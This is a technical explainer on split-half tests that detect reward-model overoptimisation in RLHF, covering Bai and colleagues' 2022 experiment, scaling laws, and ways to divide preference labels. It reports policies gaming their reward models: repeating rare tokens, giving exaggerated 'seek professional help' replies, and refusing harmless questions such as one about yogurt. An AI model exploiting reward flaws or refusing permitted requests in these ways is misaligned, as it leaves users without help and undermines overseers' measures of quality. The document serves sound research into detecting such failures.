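# Split-half robustness tests for reward models: telling generalisation from overfitting with held-out preference labels

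## What a rising reward score leaves open

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its responses. People compare pairs of responses, a second model learns to predict which one they will choose and gives each response a score, and the language model is then trained to write responses that score well. The method suits goals that people recognise easily but struggle to write down as a rule, such as being helpful in a conversation. Its weakness is that the score only estimates what people would prefer. Training is designed to raise the score, so a rise means little without a separate check that the responses also improved.

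### From comparisons to a score

Reward models are trained on preference labels, each recording which of two responses to the same prompt a judge preferred. For *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Bai, Jones and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic collected labels from crowdworkers who chatted with a model, saw two possible replies at each turn and picked the more helpful and honest one. For a separate harmlessness dataset, the workers tried to provoke bad behaviour and picked the more harmful reply. The researchers discarded comparisons where the worker had only the faintest preference and treated the rest as plain wins and losses. Such labels are noisy. Anthropic's researchers agreed with the crowdworkers only about 63% of the time.

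A preference model (PM), also called a reward model, turns the labels into a number for each response. It is usually a language model with a small extra layer that outputs a single score, r. The link between scores and choices comes from the Bradley–Terry model, a 1952 statistical model of paired comparisons. It gives each item a positive strength p and sets the chance that A beats B at p(A) / (p(A) + p(B)). Writing each strength as exp(r) gives the usual form:

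P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(B) − r(A)))

Training adjusts the preference model (PM) to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. For each label, the loss is −log P(chosen beats rejected), which is large when the PM gives the rejected response the higher score.

When two responses have equal scores, the PM predicts that judges will split evenly between them. A difference of 1 gives 1 / (1 + exp(−1)), or about 0.73, so the PM predicts that judges will pick the higher-scoring response 73% of the time. A difference of 2 predicts 88%. Score differences can also be converted to Elo points, the chess rating scale, on which a 400-point difference means odds of ten to one. One unit of PM score multiplies the odds by e, so it equals 400 / ln 10, or about 174 Elo points. Lambert (2026) points out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that adding the same constant to every score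 leaves the predictions unchanged, so a score of 3 has no meaning on its own.

The 73% is a prediction and can be wrong. Bai and colleagues found that preference models trained on helpfulness labels predicted held-out choices with probabilities that very nearly matched the actual rates. They claimed this only for responses like those in the training data, and found that the predictions were less reliable at high scores.

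### Training on the score

The language model in training is called the policy. It generates responses, the PM scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm shifts the policy towards whatever scored well. Most set-ups subtract a penalty for straying too far from the starting point, so the policy maximises the average of

r(response) − λ × KL(policy ‖ initial policy)

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. KL divergence measures how far the policy has moved. To compute it, take responses that the policy writes now, and average the logarithm of how much likelier each one has become compared with the initial policy. The unit is the nat. Zero means that nothing has changed, and 10 nats means that a typical response is now about 22,000 times likelier than it was.

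Lambert describes this penalty as still the most popular way, as of 2026, to stop a policy from changing too much. But it can be very light. Bai and colleagues set λ to 0.001 while the KL divergence typically stayed below 100 nats, so the penalty typically lowered the score by less than a tenth of a point, and they suspected that they could have done without it. Even a heavy penalty only limits how much the policy changes, and doesn't show whether the changes improved its responses.

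### Three explanations for one curve

If the average score rises by 2 points over a training run and the scores are accurate, people should prefer the new responses to the old ones about 88% of the time. The policy may well have improved that much, but errors in the preference model can produce the same rise, and the source of those errors matters a good deal.

Some of a reward model's quirks come from the finite set of noisy labels and the random seed used to train it, and would not have appeared with another set or seed. Lambert gives the example of a policy that repeats rare tokens (the word fragments from which language models build text) because an accident of reward model training made them raise the score. *Which Preferences to Train On?* (October 2026) reports a more realistic case, in which policies trained to weight harmlessness heavily refused to answer "What are some of the health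 benefits of yogurt?" It also reports that the reward model used in training rewarded these refusals, while a held-out reward model penalised them.

Other mistakes come from the labels, so any PM trained on such labels would make them. Bai and colleagues' crowdworkers did little fact-checking and often preferred responses with dead web links. A PM that learns their preferences accurately will reward dead links, whichever part of their labels it is trained on. The yogurt refusals may also come partly from the labels. They turned up on HH-RLHF, the public dataset that grew out of Anthropic's labels, and Bai and colleagues thought that a flat "I can't answer that" was probably enough to score very well on their harmlessness prompts. A second PM trained on more labels of that kind might have scored the refusals highly too.

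Lambert distinguishes overoptimisation from overfitting, though people often call both overfitting. An overfitted model does well on its training data but worse on new data from the same task. In overoptimisation, the policy does get better at what the PM measures, but that measure diverges from the goal. Past some point, true quality levels off or falls while the score keeps rising. Overfitting can contribute to this, because a PM that has overfitted its labels has more quirks for the policy to exploit. But overoptimisation can also happen with a PM that predicts fresh labels well, including those for answers with dead links.

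### New prompts, same scorer

The easiest check is to run the policy on prompts it was not trained on and score the responses with the same PM. This will catch a policy that has memorised good answers to its training prompts, but it will not catch a mistake in the PM. A PM that overrates responses with dead links, for example, will overrate them just as much on new prompts.

Bai and colleagues encountered this earlier in their project. On held-out prompts, their policy's harmlessness score lay in the upper tail of the scores in the labelled data. Many policies from that period gave the same exaggerated reply to anything remotely sensitive, such as telling users to seek professional help at the first sign of displeasure. The researchers concluded that they had overoptimised harmlessness because the score was so unusual compared with the labelled data and because they had read the responses,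 whereas a high score on new prompts alone would have been reassuring.

### Accuracy on held-out comparisons

A better check sets aside some of the labels and counts how often the PM gives the higher score to the response that the judge chose. This tests the PM, but on responses that the current policy did not write. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) stress in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that the PM scores only the current policy's responses during training, so accuracy on a benchmark of other models' responses may mislead. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) compares this to covariate shift, the standard statistical problem of fitting a model on one distribution of inputs and using it on another. Here the optimiser causes the shift, and stronger optimisation may move the policy further from anything that people labelled.

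Bai and colleagues' final preference model was right on 74% of held-out comparisons between responses from their initial models, 70% where an earlier preference model had pre-selected the responses, and 67% where the responses came from RLHF-trained policies. It had been trained on data from all three sources. Part of the drop is probably because good responses are harder to tell apart, but those are the responses an optimised policy produces.

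Two PMs with equal accuracy can also harm a policy by different amounts. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) shows this algebraically for a policy that trains on pairs of responses. Flipping the label on one pair changes the update by an amount proportional to the gradient of that pair's log-probability margin. This gradient is the direction in which the policy must move to favour one response over the other. The harm therefore depends on which pairs the PM mislabels, and the pairs come from the policy as it changes during training. The paper offers this as a possible explanation for its results but did not measure the effect.

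### How well accuracy has predicted policy quality

In the best-known early test, *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) trained ten reward models on data with different shares of the labels flipped. Each model in turn served as the true reward, with the other nine as imperfect proxies, which made 90 pairs. For each pair, they compared the proxy's accuracy with how much a policy optimised against it improved, as scored by the "true" model. The rank correlation was 0.75 for best-of-n sampling, in which the reward model picks the highest-scoring of n responses, and 0.61 for proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common reinforcement learning algorithm. Wen and colleagues called the relationship weak. The coefficients are not negligible, but reward models of similar accuracy yielded policies of quite different quality, so one reward model's accuracy does not reliably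 predict how good the resulting policy will be. *The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF* (2024) reported that moderately accurate reward models produced better language models than the most accurate ones.

Wen and colleagues tested accuracy on responses from the model about to be optimised, but this did not consistently improve the check. The correlation fell from 0.75 to 0.64 for best-of-n and rose from 0.61 to 0.65 for PPO. For PPO, testing on pairs whose better response ranked near the top helped more, which fits the idea that errors matter most on the kinds of responses the optimised policy produces.

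Later studies make the picture more detailed, though not much more comforting:

- Razin and colleagues proved that even a perfectly accurate reward model can teach arbitrarily slowly if it gives nearly equal scores to the responses that the policy is likely to write. Accuracy counts only the order of the scores and ignores the gaps between them.
- Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, found a correlation of 0.87 between benchmark accuracy and best-of-16 results across 113 reward models. With PPO, across 17 reward models, accuracy helped to spot the poor ones, but everything from decent to good led to about the same result. Results dropped sharply when the reward model and the policy started from different fine-tuned versions of a model, even though both versions descended from the same base model.
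- *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) found a negative correlation between accuracy on that same benchmark and improvement of the policy. Accuracy on prompts close to the training prompts was a better guide.
- *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), which deals with the preferences of individual users, found rank correlations of only 0.03 to 0.37 between benchmark results and the results of best-of-n or PPO.

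Accuracy therefore seems useful for ruling out bad preference models and for predicting the results of mild optimisation such as best-of-n, but it is poor at predicting the results of sustained training.

In *ECHO* (October 2026), Li, Javanmardi and colleagues found that policies that ranked responses better tended to produce worse samples. They compared 17 runs of preference optimisation on the language model Llama-2, each of which trained the policy directly on preference data, without a separate PM. They measured how often each policy gave the preferred one of two held-out responses the higher probability. They also sampled one response from each policy to each of 300 new prompts and had two public reward models compare it with the original model's response. Policies that ranked better tended to win fewer of these comparisons, with rank correlations of −0.78 and −0.79. Li and colleagues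 trace the worst failures to a shift in the model's internal state that moves preferred and rejected responses together, which barely changes a loss based on their difference. In one run on a separate dataset of driving decisions, the policy put the best response first in 99.5% of unseen lists, but almost every text it generated degenerated into repeating a single token.

This result applies to PMs only by analogy, because the ranking was the policy's own. The runs also started from models with no instruction training, and reward models graded the responses. Still, the result shows how far a ranking measure on fixed responses can differ from the quality of what a policy writes.

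Ideally, one would check the reward against the truth on the policy's own responses throughout training. This is possible when there is an answer key. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) did this for 25,600 samples per run and found that the average reward stayed 0.04 to 0.06 below the policy's true accuracy over all 100 training steps. Helpfulness has no answer key, and asking people to judge new responses at every stage is slow and expensive.

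The split-half test, which Bai and colleagues introduced in 2022, uses existing preference labels as a partial substitute for new ones. It divides the labels into two halves and trains a separate preference model (PM) on each. The policy is trained against one, the train PM, while the other, the test PM, only scores the policy's responses as they change. If the train PM's score keeps rising and the test PM's does not, the policy is probably exploiting quirks of the train PM. A rise in both scores could still come from mistakes that the two PMs share.

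## The experiment that introduced the test

Researchers had scored policies with held-out reward models before. Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) built WebGPT, which answers questions by browsing the web. They trained a "validation" reward model with 175 billion parameters on a separate part of their data and used its scores in many experiments because human ratings were noisy and expensive. A few months later, Bai and colleagues used the same idea in the split-half test to examine the reward model itself.

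### Seven sizes and two sets of runs

The experiment used the paper's "static" dataset, which leaves out labels on responses from RLHF-trained policies. It held 44,000 helpfulness and 42,000 harmlessness comparisons between responses from the initial model. Another 52,000 helpfulness and 2,000 harmlessness comparisons involved responses that an earlier preference model had picked as the best of several, most often 16. The total was 140,000 comparisons, or about 70,000 in each half.

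Bai and colleagues trained PMs of seven sizes, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters, each roughly four times the size of the last. They started each PM from a pretrained language model, trained it on comparisons built from StackExchange, Reddit and Wikipedia, and then trained it for one pass over the crowdworkers' labels, which was the only stage that depended on the split.

The policies came in the same seven sizes, and the researchers trained them in two sets:

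- In one set, all seven policies trained against the same 52B train PM.
- In the other, each policy trained against a train PM of its own size, so a 13M policy had a 13M train PM.

All seven test PMs scored every policy during training, which gave 49 pairings of policy and test PM in each set. To make the scores comparable, the researchers subtracted each PM's mean score on a held-out set of samples. The main training settings were:

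| Setting | Value |
|---|---|
| Algorithm | PPO, with two passes over each sample |
| Learning rate | 1% of the pretraining rate, after a linear warm-up over 25,000 samples |
| PPO clipping, which limits the effect of a single update | 0.2 |
| KL coefficient λ | 0.001 |
| Longest response | 32 tokens |

Thirty-two tokens is about 25 words, and the paper's other runs allowed 128. The limit rules out at least one familiar exploit, writing a very long answer where a short one would be better. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) mentions optimised policies that did this. A policy with more room to write might exploit its train PM sooner, or in other ways.

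### Where the scores parted

In every case, the train and test PM scores were close early in training and later diverged, with the test PM giving the lower score. The paper places the divergence at about 150,000 training samples. Bai and colleagues interpreted this as the policy over-optimising against the train PM, which had become overconfident about the policy's responses. The test PM was trained on different labels, so it was not overconfident in the same way.

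The 150,000 figure comes from those 2022 runs and isn't a safe training length for other runs. A different learning rate or number of passes changes how far the policy moves per sample, and so probably changes when the scores diverge.

Policies trained against small PMs eventually scored badly on the 52B PM. Some runs became unstable, and the researchers cut them short. Small policies were generally harder to keep stable, probably because almost all the labels compared responses from 52B models. The PMs had therefore been trained on little text like that of a 13M model.

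### Reward and the square root of KL

When Bai and colleagues plotted PM score against the square root of the KL divergence, much of each curve was close to a straight line. The lines for policies of different sizes were also roughly parallel when those policies were trained and scored with the same PMs.

Their explanation is that the policy changes only a little. Suppose training multiplies the initial probability of each response y by 1 + εv(y), where ε is a small number and v describes which responses become likelier. The probabilities must still add up to one, so v averages zero over the initial policy's responses. With r for the PM's score, the two quantities of interest are then

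reward gain = ε × average of v·r

KL ≈ (ε² / 2) × average of v²

The KL divergence has no term in plain ε because it is at its minimum, zero, when nothing has changed. The reward does have one, since nobody had optimised the initial policy for this reward and it had no reason to sit at a peak. So the gain grows with ε and the KL with ε², which makes the gain proportional to the square root of the KL. Eliminating ε gives

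reward gain ≈ ρσ√(2 KL)

where σ is the standard deviation of the scores that the initial policy's responses receive, and ρ is the correlation between v and r. Moving from 1 nat to 4 nats doubles the gain, so the first nat buys as much reward as the next three.

A policy can move a long way from its starting point and still stay on a straight line, so the straight lines don't show that most of RLHF training stays within this region of small changes, as Bai and colleagues inferred. If the initial policy's scores follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, the most reward a policy can gain for a given KL is exactly σ√(2 KL), however large the KL becomes.

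They also guessed that the line might be an upper bound on reward. Mroueh (2024) proved a version of this in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*. If the initial policy's rewards have tails no heavier than a normal distribution's, no policy, however it is trained, can gain more than √(2σ² KL), where σ² bounds the spread of those rewards. Somewhat heavier tails raise the bound by a term proportional to the KL itself, so reward could rise faster if the PM gives a few responses extremely high scores.

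The ceiling applies to any fixed scoring function, good or bad, so a train PM's score can climb along the line while the responses get worse. Gao and colleagues observed this in a simulation. A 6B "gold" reward model stood in for human judges and labelled the comparisons, smaller proxy models learned from its labels, and policies optimised the proxies. The proxy scores eventually grew roughly in line with √KL, though with a bend early on, and straight-line fits predicted them poorly. The gold scores followed different curves. With d = √KL, the gold reward was

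- d(α − βd) for best-of-n sampling
- d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning

Both curves rise to a peak and then fall, with α setting the initial rise and β the strength of the decline. Reinforcement learning used far more KL than best-of-n for the same amount of optimisation, so √KL distances are comparable only between runs that use the same method.

The peak also depends on the number of labels. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, argue that the achievable true gain grows roughly as √min(K, log M), where K is the KL divergence and M the number of comparisons, so it stops growing once K passes log M. They tested the dependence on M with a 70B gold model and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For their smallest proxy, √log M explained 99.2% of the variance in peak gain and log M explained 99.0%, so the data support slow growth more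 firmly than the exact formula. The data come from best-of-n and an idealised form of reinforcement learning, with no actual policy training. If the formula holds, halving 140,000 labels lowers the ceiling by only about 3%.

### Less robust at higher scores

The first of Bai and colleagues' two main conclusions from the split-half runs was that RLHF gradually becomes less robust at higher PM scores. The curves fit this, but score, training time and distance from the initial policy all rose together, so the experiment doesn't show which of them matters. The simulation by Gao and colleagues suggests it is distance, because when they varied the KL penalty, the gold score depended only on how far the policy had moved.

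The shape of the curves also says something about the errors. Suppose a PM's score were the true quality plus independent noise, both normally distributed. Gao and colleagues show that the expected true gain would then be a fixed share of the gain in score:

variance of quality / (variance of quality + variance of noise)

If the test PM simply had its own independent noise, it would register the same share of the training PM's gain throughout training. Instead, the scores agree for 150,000 samples and then diverge, which suggests errors that grow as the policy moves away from the kind of response that people labelled. This interpretation is tentative, because a constant share would also produce a gap too small to notice while scores have barely risen. In the simulation, though, the gold score eventually fell, which this kind of noise can't cause.

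### Whether larger preference models are more robust

The second conclusion was that larger PMs are more robust than smaller ones. Comparing the two sets of runs gives decent evidence for this. A 13M policy trained against a 52B PM and one trained against a 13M PM differ by design only in the size of the train PM, and training against small PMs led to worse results. The set in which each policy trained against a PM of its own size could not show this alone, because policy size and PM size increase together.

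The weakness is that a 52B PM did the scoring, and it may share some preferences with a 52B train PM that it doesn't share with smaller ones. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* raises a similar worry about its own experiments, where the gold model and the models trained on its labels came from the same family.

In an appendix, Bai and colleagues also plotted each test PM's score against policy size, using the policies after 200,000 training samples. The lines were steeper for larger test PMs, which suggested to them that larger PMs are better at telling policies apart. They equated this with being more robust.

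The second step is doubtful. A robust PM stays accurate while a policy is trained to raise its score, and no policy had been trained against these test PMs. The slope also depends on the scale of the scores. Doubling all of a PM's scores would double its slope without changing any rankings or making the PM harder to exploit. Subtracting the mean doesn't help, because it shifts the line without changing its slope. Larger PMs probably did discriminate better, since they also predicted held-out choices more accurately, but this doesn't show that they were more robust.

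The evidence conflicts on whether reward models that are better at telling preferred responses from rejected ones are also more robust to optimisation. Gao and colleagues found weak evidence that two reward models with equal validation loss are equally robust, regardless of the mix of model size and data that produced that loss.

*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* found that more accurate judges did not always train better policies when the judges wrote out a verdict on pairs of stories. Judges that reasoned before answering were more accurate on fixed comparisons than judges that answered directly, at every size from 0.6B to 14B. Yet the direct-answer judges trained the better policy in seven of eight matched settings, according to a 32B gold judge. An earlier version of one reasoning judge, with 79.2% accuracy, also trained a better policy than a later version with 82.3%. The gold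 judge itself answered directly, which may have biased it towards policies trained by direct-answer judges. When a different judge compared outputs from two of the settings, those policies won only 42 of 80 comparisons.

Later work mostly supports Bai and colleagues on the effect of size. Gao and colleagues kept the policy at 1.2B parameters and the training data at 90,000 comparisons, and varied the proxy from 3M to 3B parameters. Larger proxies led to better gold scores and a weaker decline. This tests the effect of size more directly than the slopes do, because it measures the policy's score on an independent standard while the policy optimises the proxy. RLHF Book's *Lecture 9*, which still teaches the split-half procedure as a way to measure overoptimisation, cautions that a model trained on gold-model labels is a proxy for another proxy.

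*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* also found gains from larger judges, even judges larger than the policy. The trend was clear for direct answers but less reliable with reasoning, where an 8B judge did slightly better than a 14B one.

The effect of policy size is less clear. In Gao and colleagues' simulation, policies of 1.2B and 6B parameters reached their best gold score at almost the same KL. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* found that, with a 4B reasoning judge, a 4B policy peaked at around step 320 and an 8B policy at around step 130. A larger policy may therefore exploit the weaknesses of a small reward model sooner, at least in some set-ups.

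### Failing together

Bai and colleagues called their experiments inconclusive because the train and test PMs "may exhibit correlated robustness failures". Both PMs learned from the same pool of crowdworkers and had the same kinds of earlier training, so both could overrate the same responses, such as those with dead links, without their scores diverging. The agreement over the first 150,000 samples is therefore weaker evidence of robustness than the later divergence is of overfitting.

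The same paper's comparisons with crowdworkers showed that PM scores could overstate improvement. In earlier work on held-out scoring, Nakano and colleagues found that their validation model predicted human preferences well for best-of-n sampling, but they claimed this only for policies that had not been optimised against a reward model with reinforcement learning. The split-half test is meant to evaluate policies that were trained that way.

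## Dividing the labels into two halves

The split-half test can only detect errors that differ between the two PMs. How the labels are divided partly determines which errors the PMs share. If a worker who is biased towards bullet points labelled data in both halves, both PMs may overrate bullet points. If all of that worker's labels are in one half, probably only one PM will overrate them.

Bai and colleagues don't name the unit they assigned to each half. The main options are:

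| Unit of the split | Errors that become independent | Errors that stay shared |
|---|---|---|
| Single comparison | Chance errors in individual labels | Quirks of a prompt, conversation or annotator |
| Prompt or whole conversation | The above, plus quirks of particular prompts and conversations | Tastes of individual annotators |
| Annotator | Chance errors and the tastes of individual annotators | Quirks of prompts that several annotators labelled |
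| Date or source | Quirks of one period or dataset | Tastes of annotators who worked on both, quirks of prompts that recur |

Whichever unit one chooses, the PMs still share what they inherit from pretraining and the biases that all the annotators have in common.

### Turns of the same conversation

A conversation in Anthropic's data typically contains about four comparisons, and after each one it continues from the reply the crowdworker picked. If a coin flip assigns each comparison to a half, all four land in the same half with probability 2 × (1/2)⁴, or 1/8, so seven in eight such conversations would have comparisons in both halves.

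Suppose a worker asks for a pasta recipe, prefers reply A to reply B, and then asks for a vegetarian version. If the first comparison goes to the test half and the second to the train half, the train PM is trained on a second prompt that includes reply A. Only chosen replies carry forward, so this shows that reply A won. The direct effect is probably small, because both replies to the second message have the same history and the training loss depends only on the difference between their scores. The bigger leak is that both halves contain the same worker's judgements on the same topic. If this worker liked chatty recipes that day, both PMs are trained on comparisons that reflect that preference.

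Splitting by comparison leaks more information between the halves when the labels come from rankings, because comparisons from the same ranking are partly redundant. If the train half records that A beat B and B beat C, it already implies the result of A against C, which may be in the test half. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), which introduced OpenAI's InstructGPT models, had labellers rank four to nine responses to each prompt, yielding 6 to 36 comparisons. When the researchers shuffled these comparisons into one dataset, the reward model overfit in a single pass, so they kept all the comparisons from a prompt in one batch.

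Leaks like these make the two PMs more alike, so their scores diverge later and the policy looks more robust than it is. Keeping all the labels for a prompt or conversation in the same half avoids this and has almost no downside.

It is also safer to group near-identical prompts before splitting and assign each group to a single half, so that near-duplicates don't end up in both. The InstructGPT researchers removed prompts that shared a long opening with another prompt, and they divided their data by user ID so that no customer's prompts appeared in both training and test sets. Separate datasets can also overlap. *Skywork-Reward* (2024) reports that its 80,000 training pairs, like other widely used preference datasets, included prompts from the test set of RewardBench, a benchmark for reward models. Removing about 3,000 pairs improved the resulting reward models.

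### The same annotators in both halves

When Bai and colleagues identified their most prolific crowdworkers, they found that roughly 20 people had produced about 80% of the data. If that share held for the 140,000 comparisons in the split-half experiment, each of these workers contributed about 5,600 comparisons on average, from some 1,400 conversations. A random split by conversation would give each PM about 700 conversations from each worker. The two PMs would then train on different labels that mostly reflect the same 20 people's preferences, in about the same proportions.

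*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) calls it "perilous" to have the same labellers train and evaluate a model, because training rewards the model for exploiting quirks of the labelling process. Evaluating with a test PM trained on the same labellers' preferences carries much of this risk.

Models can learn patterns specific to individual annotators. In *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?*, Geva, Goldberg and Berant (2019) studied three language-understanding datasets written by crowdworkers. On one, a model could often tell which of the five most productive workers had written an example. On another, accuracy was up to 23 points lower when the test examples came from annotators absent from the training data than with a random split of the same size. Those examples were not simply harder, because moving a small share of an annotator's examples into the training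 set raised accuracy by 10 to 20 points on two of the datasets. The third and largest dataset, with 380 annotators, showed little effect.

These models learned to answer questions rather than predict preferences. But Anthropic's crowdworkers also wrote the human side of each conversation, so a preference model could in principle recognise a worker's style and reward what that worker tends to like.

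The direct evidence on preferences suggests a smaller effect. The InstructGPT researchers divided their labellers into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. The models predicted the held-out group's choices with 69.6% accuracy, compared with 72.4% for the labellers they were trained on. This 2.8-point gap is about an eighth of the models' margin over guessing. However, the labellers were a screened team of about 40 contractors, and the accuracies are averages over ordinary responses. Training pushes a policy towards responses the reward model overrates, so the policy could exploit a taste particular to the training labellers even if that taste hardly affects average accuracy.

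If the data record who labelled what, splitting by annotator is therefore the better default. With Anthropic's data, it would also keep each conversation in one half, since each worker held their own conversations. But each half would then depend heavily on about ten people, and the two groups may want different things. Whether the resulting gap is a false alarm depends on whom the policy should please, and in a general assistant, a gain that only one group recognises isn't worth much.

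Annotators should be grouped by how much they labelled, then split at random within each group so that the halves come out equal. In *Cascading Biases* (2022), models trained on the third of annotators who relied most on mental shortcuts almost always generalised worse than models trained on randomly chosen annotators, so it matters who ends up in each half. It also helps to run a random split by conversation at the same size, because any extra gap in the annotator split roughly estimates how much the policy gained from individual annotators' tastes.

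Some datasets have several annotators for each comparison, which makes it impossible to separate both people and prompts without losing labels. *ResponseRank* (2025) describes MultiPref as having 10,461 comparisons on 5,323 prompts, with four labels per comparison from a pool of 227 annotators. One can split both the prompts and the annotators into halves A and B, then keep only the labels whose prompt and annotator are both in A or both in B. Each PM gets a quarter of the labels, and the remaining half go unused.

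### Splitting by date or source

Training the test PM on later labels helps check whether the policy's gains would still count next month, but the labels may have changed for good reasons. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), which covers chat models repeatedly improved in production, reports that reward models predicted only about 55–60% of choices in later batches of ordinary chat comparisons. One model scored 61.9% on the next batch, and its successor, whose training data included that batch, scored 74.2%. People also change their minds. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) fitted models to individual participants' answers from one session and tested them on later sessions. For one group of participants, the models got worse over time in three of four settings.

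Two preference models trained on labels from different periods may therefore disagree before the policy has exploited either one. This makes a date split hard to interpret as a test of overoptimisation, though it is a useful extra test of whether gains last.

Splitting by source can be worse still. In Anthropic's static dataset, a PM trained only on the portion with pre-selected responses would have learned almost entirely from helpfulness labels. Bai and colleagues found that PMs trained mainly on either helpfulness or harmlessness did much worse than chance on the other. Dividing each source and each type of label separately is better, because both halves then contain the same mixture.

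### Prompts for training and scoring

Policy training needs prompts but no labels. Bai and colleagues got their prompts by removing the responses from the comparisons used to train the preference model (PM). They say that neither the policy nor the train PM had seen the test half, so the prompts in the split-half runs presumably came from the train half.

The train half is the right source for the policy's training prompts. If the policy were trained on test-half prompts, the test PM would score its responses to prompts for which it had already learned particular answers. Using the train half also keeps the prompts close to the train PM's training data. Malik and colleagues found that results dropped significantly when PPO prompts came from a different distribution than the reward model's training prompts.

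For their main runs, Bai and colleagues added 369,000 prompts generated by a language model that was shown about ten human-written examples at a time. In a split-half test, the examples used to generate prompts should come only from the train half.

The prompts used for scoring should belong to neither half. The train PM has already learned from labelled responses to the train-half prompts and the test PM hasn't, which could by itself create a gap between their scores on those prompts. Fresh prompts avoid this, and they are easy to collect because nobody has to label responses to them. If scores vary by about one point from prompt to prompt, 2,000 prompts are enough to estimate the average to within roughly 0.02 points. In multi-turn data, these prompts should come from conversations that neither PM has seen.

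### What halving costs

With half the labels, both PMs are somewhat less accurate. For PMs trained only on helpfulness data, Bai and colleagues fitted

accuracy ≈ 0.72 + 0.007 log(P / 10¹¹) + 0.015 log(D / 80,000)

where P is the number of parameters and D the number of comparisons. Halving D lowers accuracy by 0.015 × log 2. The paper doesn't state the base of the logarithm. With natural logarithms the loss is 1.0 percentage point, and with base 10 it is 0.45.

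To make up for the lost labels, a PM would have to be 2^(0.015/0.007), or about 4.4, times as large, whichever base the logarithm uses. Bai and colleagues' PM sizes were roughly a factor of four apart, so halving the labels lowers accuracy about as much as moving down one size. The formula may not carry over to other data. On a summarisation dataset, accuracy changed sharply between models with a few hundred million parameters and those with a few billion, and no simple formula fitted.

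Small datasets can lose much more when halved. In Gao and colleagues' simulation, reward models of every size performed close to chance when trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, and optimising against them barely improved the gold score. Larger models didn't need much less data to pass this threshold, although the researchers noted that this contradicted some of their internal findings. By this measure, a dataset needs at least 4,000 comparisons before it is halved, and probably more with human labels, since the gold model's labels had no noise.

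Many public datasets are large enough to split in half. *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (2026) halved four of them for another purpose, training a weak model on one half and using it to teach a stronger model on the other. The halves ranged from 8,854 comparisons for HelpSteer3 to 57,698 for Anthropic's helpfulness data.

Extra passes over the remaining labels don't seem to help. Gao and colleagues found that training for four passes instead of one left the gold score unchanged, while one pass over four times as many comparisons raised it substantially. They also found less overoptimisation with more data. A team that later trains its final PM on all the labels can expect it to withstand somewhat more optimisation than the train PM did, so the split-half result slightly underestimates the final PM's robustness.

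### How the ceiling depends on the number of labels

Aouad and colleagues use a simplified model to derive their scaling law, which bounds how much M comparisons can improve a policy. Each response has a true reward, drawn independently from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and a prompt makes a random fraction p of all responses suitable. Annotators compare M pairs of responses. The policy receives the results and selects a suitable response, while staying within KL divergence K of an initial policy that contains no information about the rewards.

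Two arguments limit its average gain:

- **The KL budget.** A standard inequality says that, for any positive t, the gain is at most K/t + tσ²/2. Choosing t = √(2K)/σ makes this as small as possible and gives σ√(2K).
- **The labels.** M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, of which about 2pM suit a given prompt. The policy has learned nothing about the rest, so picking one of them gains nothing on average. At best it finds the top response among those compared, and the expected maximum of N normal draws is at most σ√(2 log N).

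Together they give

gain ≤ σ√(2 min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

or, without the constants, growth as √min(log M, K).

To show that a policy can come close to the upper bound, Aouad and colleagues take about √(2M) responses and compare every pair, which uses at most M comparisons and reveals the full ranking. The policy then picks the best suitable response that its KL budget allows. When M and K are large, this comes within a factor of about √2 of the bound. With noisy labels, ranking responses by their share of wins gives the same rate of growth. Ordinary preference datasets don't compare every pair, so real PMs may fall well short of the bound.

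The researchers sampled 600 responses to each of 1,000 user prompts and used their 70B gold model to label 300 pairs per prompt. They trained proxies of 0.6B, 1.7B and 4B parameters on growing subsets of these comparisons, adding all of a prompt's pairs together. They then used each proxy to pick the best of n responses to each of 128 new prompts, with n up to 8,192, and recorded the highest average gold reward at any n.

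The curve a + b√log M explained 97–99% of the variance in this peak across the three proxy sizes. For the smallest proxy, a curve in √M explained 80% and one in M only 57%. When the researchers drew labels at random from the gold model's preference probabilities, about a third of the labels changed and the fit fell to around 95%. For the smallest proxy, log M then fit slightly better than √log M. The close fit with as few as 600 comparisons suggests that newer models may not need 2,000 to learn something useful.

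The law's constants matter more than its short form, √min(log M, K), suggests. Choosing the best of 8,192 responses uses only about 8 nats of KL, and log M passes 8 at around 3,000 comparisons. Taken literally, the short form predicts no gain from labels beyond that point, but more labels kept helping. This may be because the fraction p is very small, which is plausible since few responses suit any one prompt, or because the proxies were far below the ceiling.

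The same uncertainty affects the cost of halving. The loss of about 3% given earlier assumes the pure form, in which going from 300,000 to 150,000 comparisons multiplies the ceiling by √(log 150,000 / log 300,000), or 0.972. The fitted curve has an intercept, so the proportional loss is

b(√log 300,000 − √log 150,000) / (a + b√log 300,000)

and the paper gives no values for a and b. If a is negative, the same drop comes out of a smaller total. For example, a line that reached zero gain at 100 comparisons would imply a loss of 7%. A positive a would imply less than 3%. Either way, halving seems affordable for a dataset of this size.

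### Unequal, repeated and swapped splits

Ordinary accuracy tests need few held-out labels. Bai and colleagues' standard split was 95:5, and 5% of their static data is 7,000 comparisons, enough to estimate accuracy to within about one percentage point. But a test PM needs more, because it has to learn from its share. By their formula, a PM trained on 7,000 comparisons instead of 70,000 would lose 3.5 points of accuracy if the logarithm is natural, or 1.5 if it is base 10.

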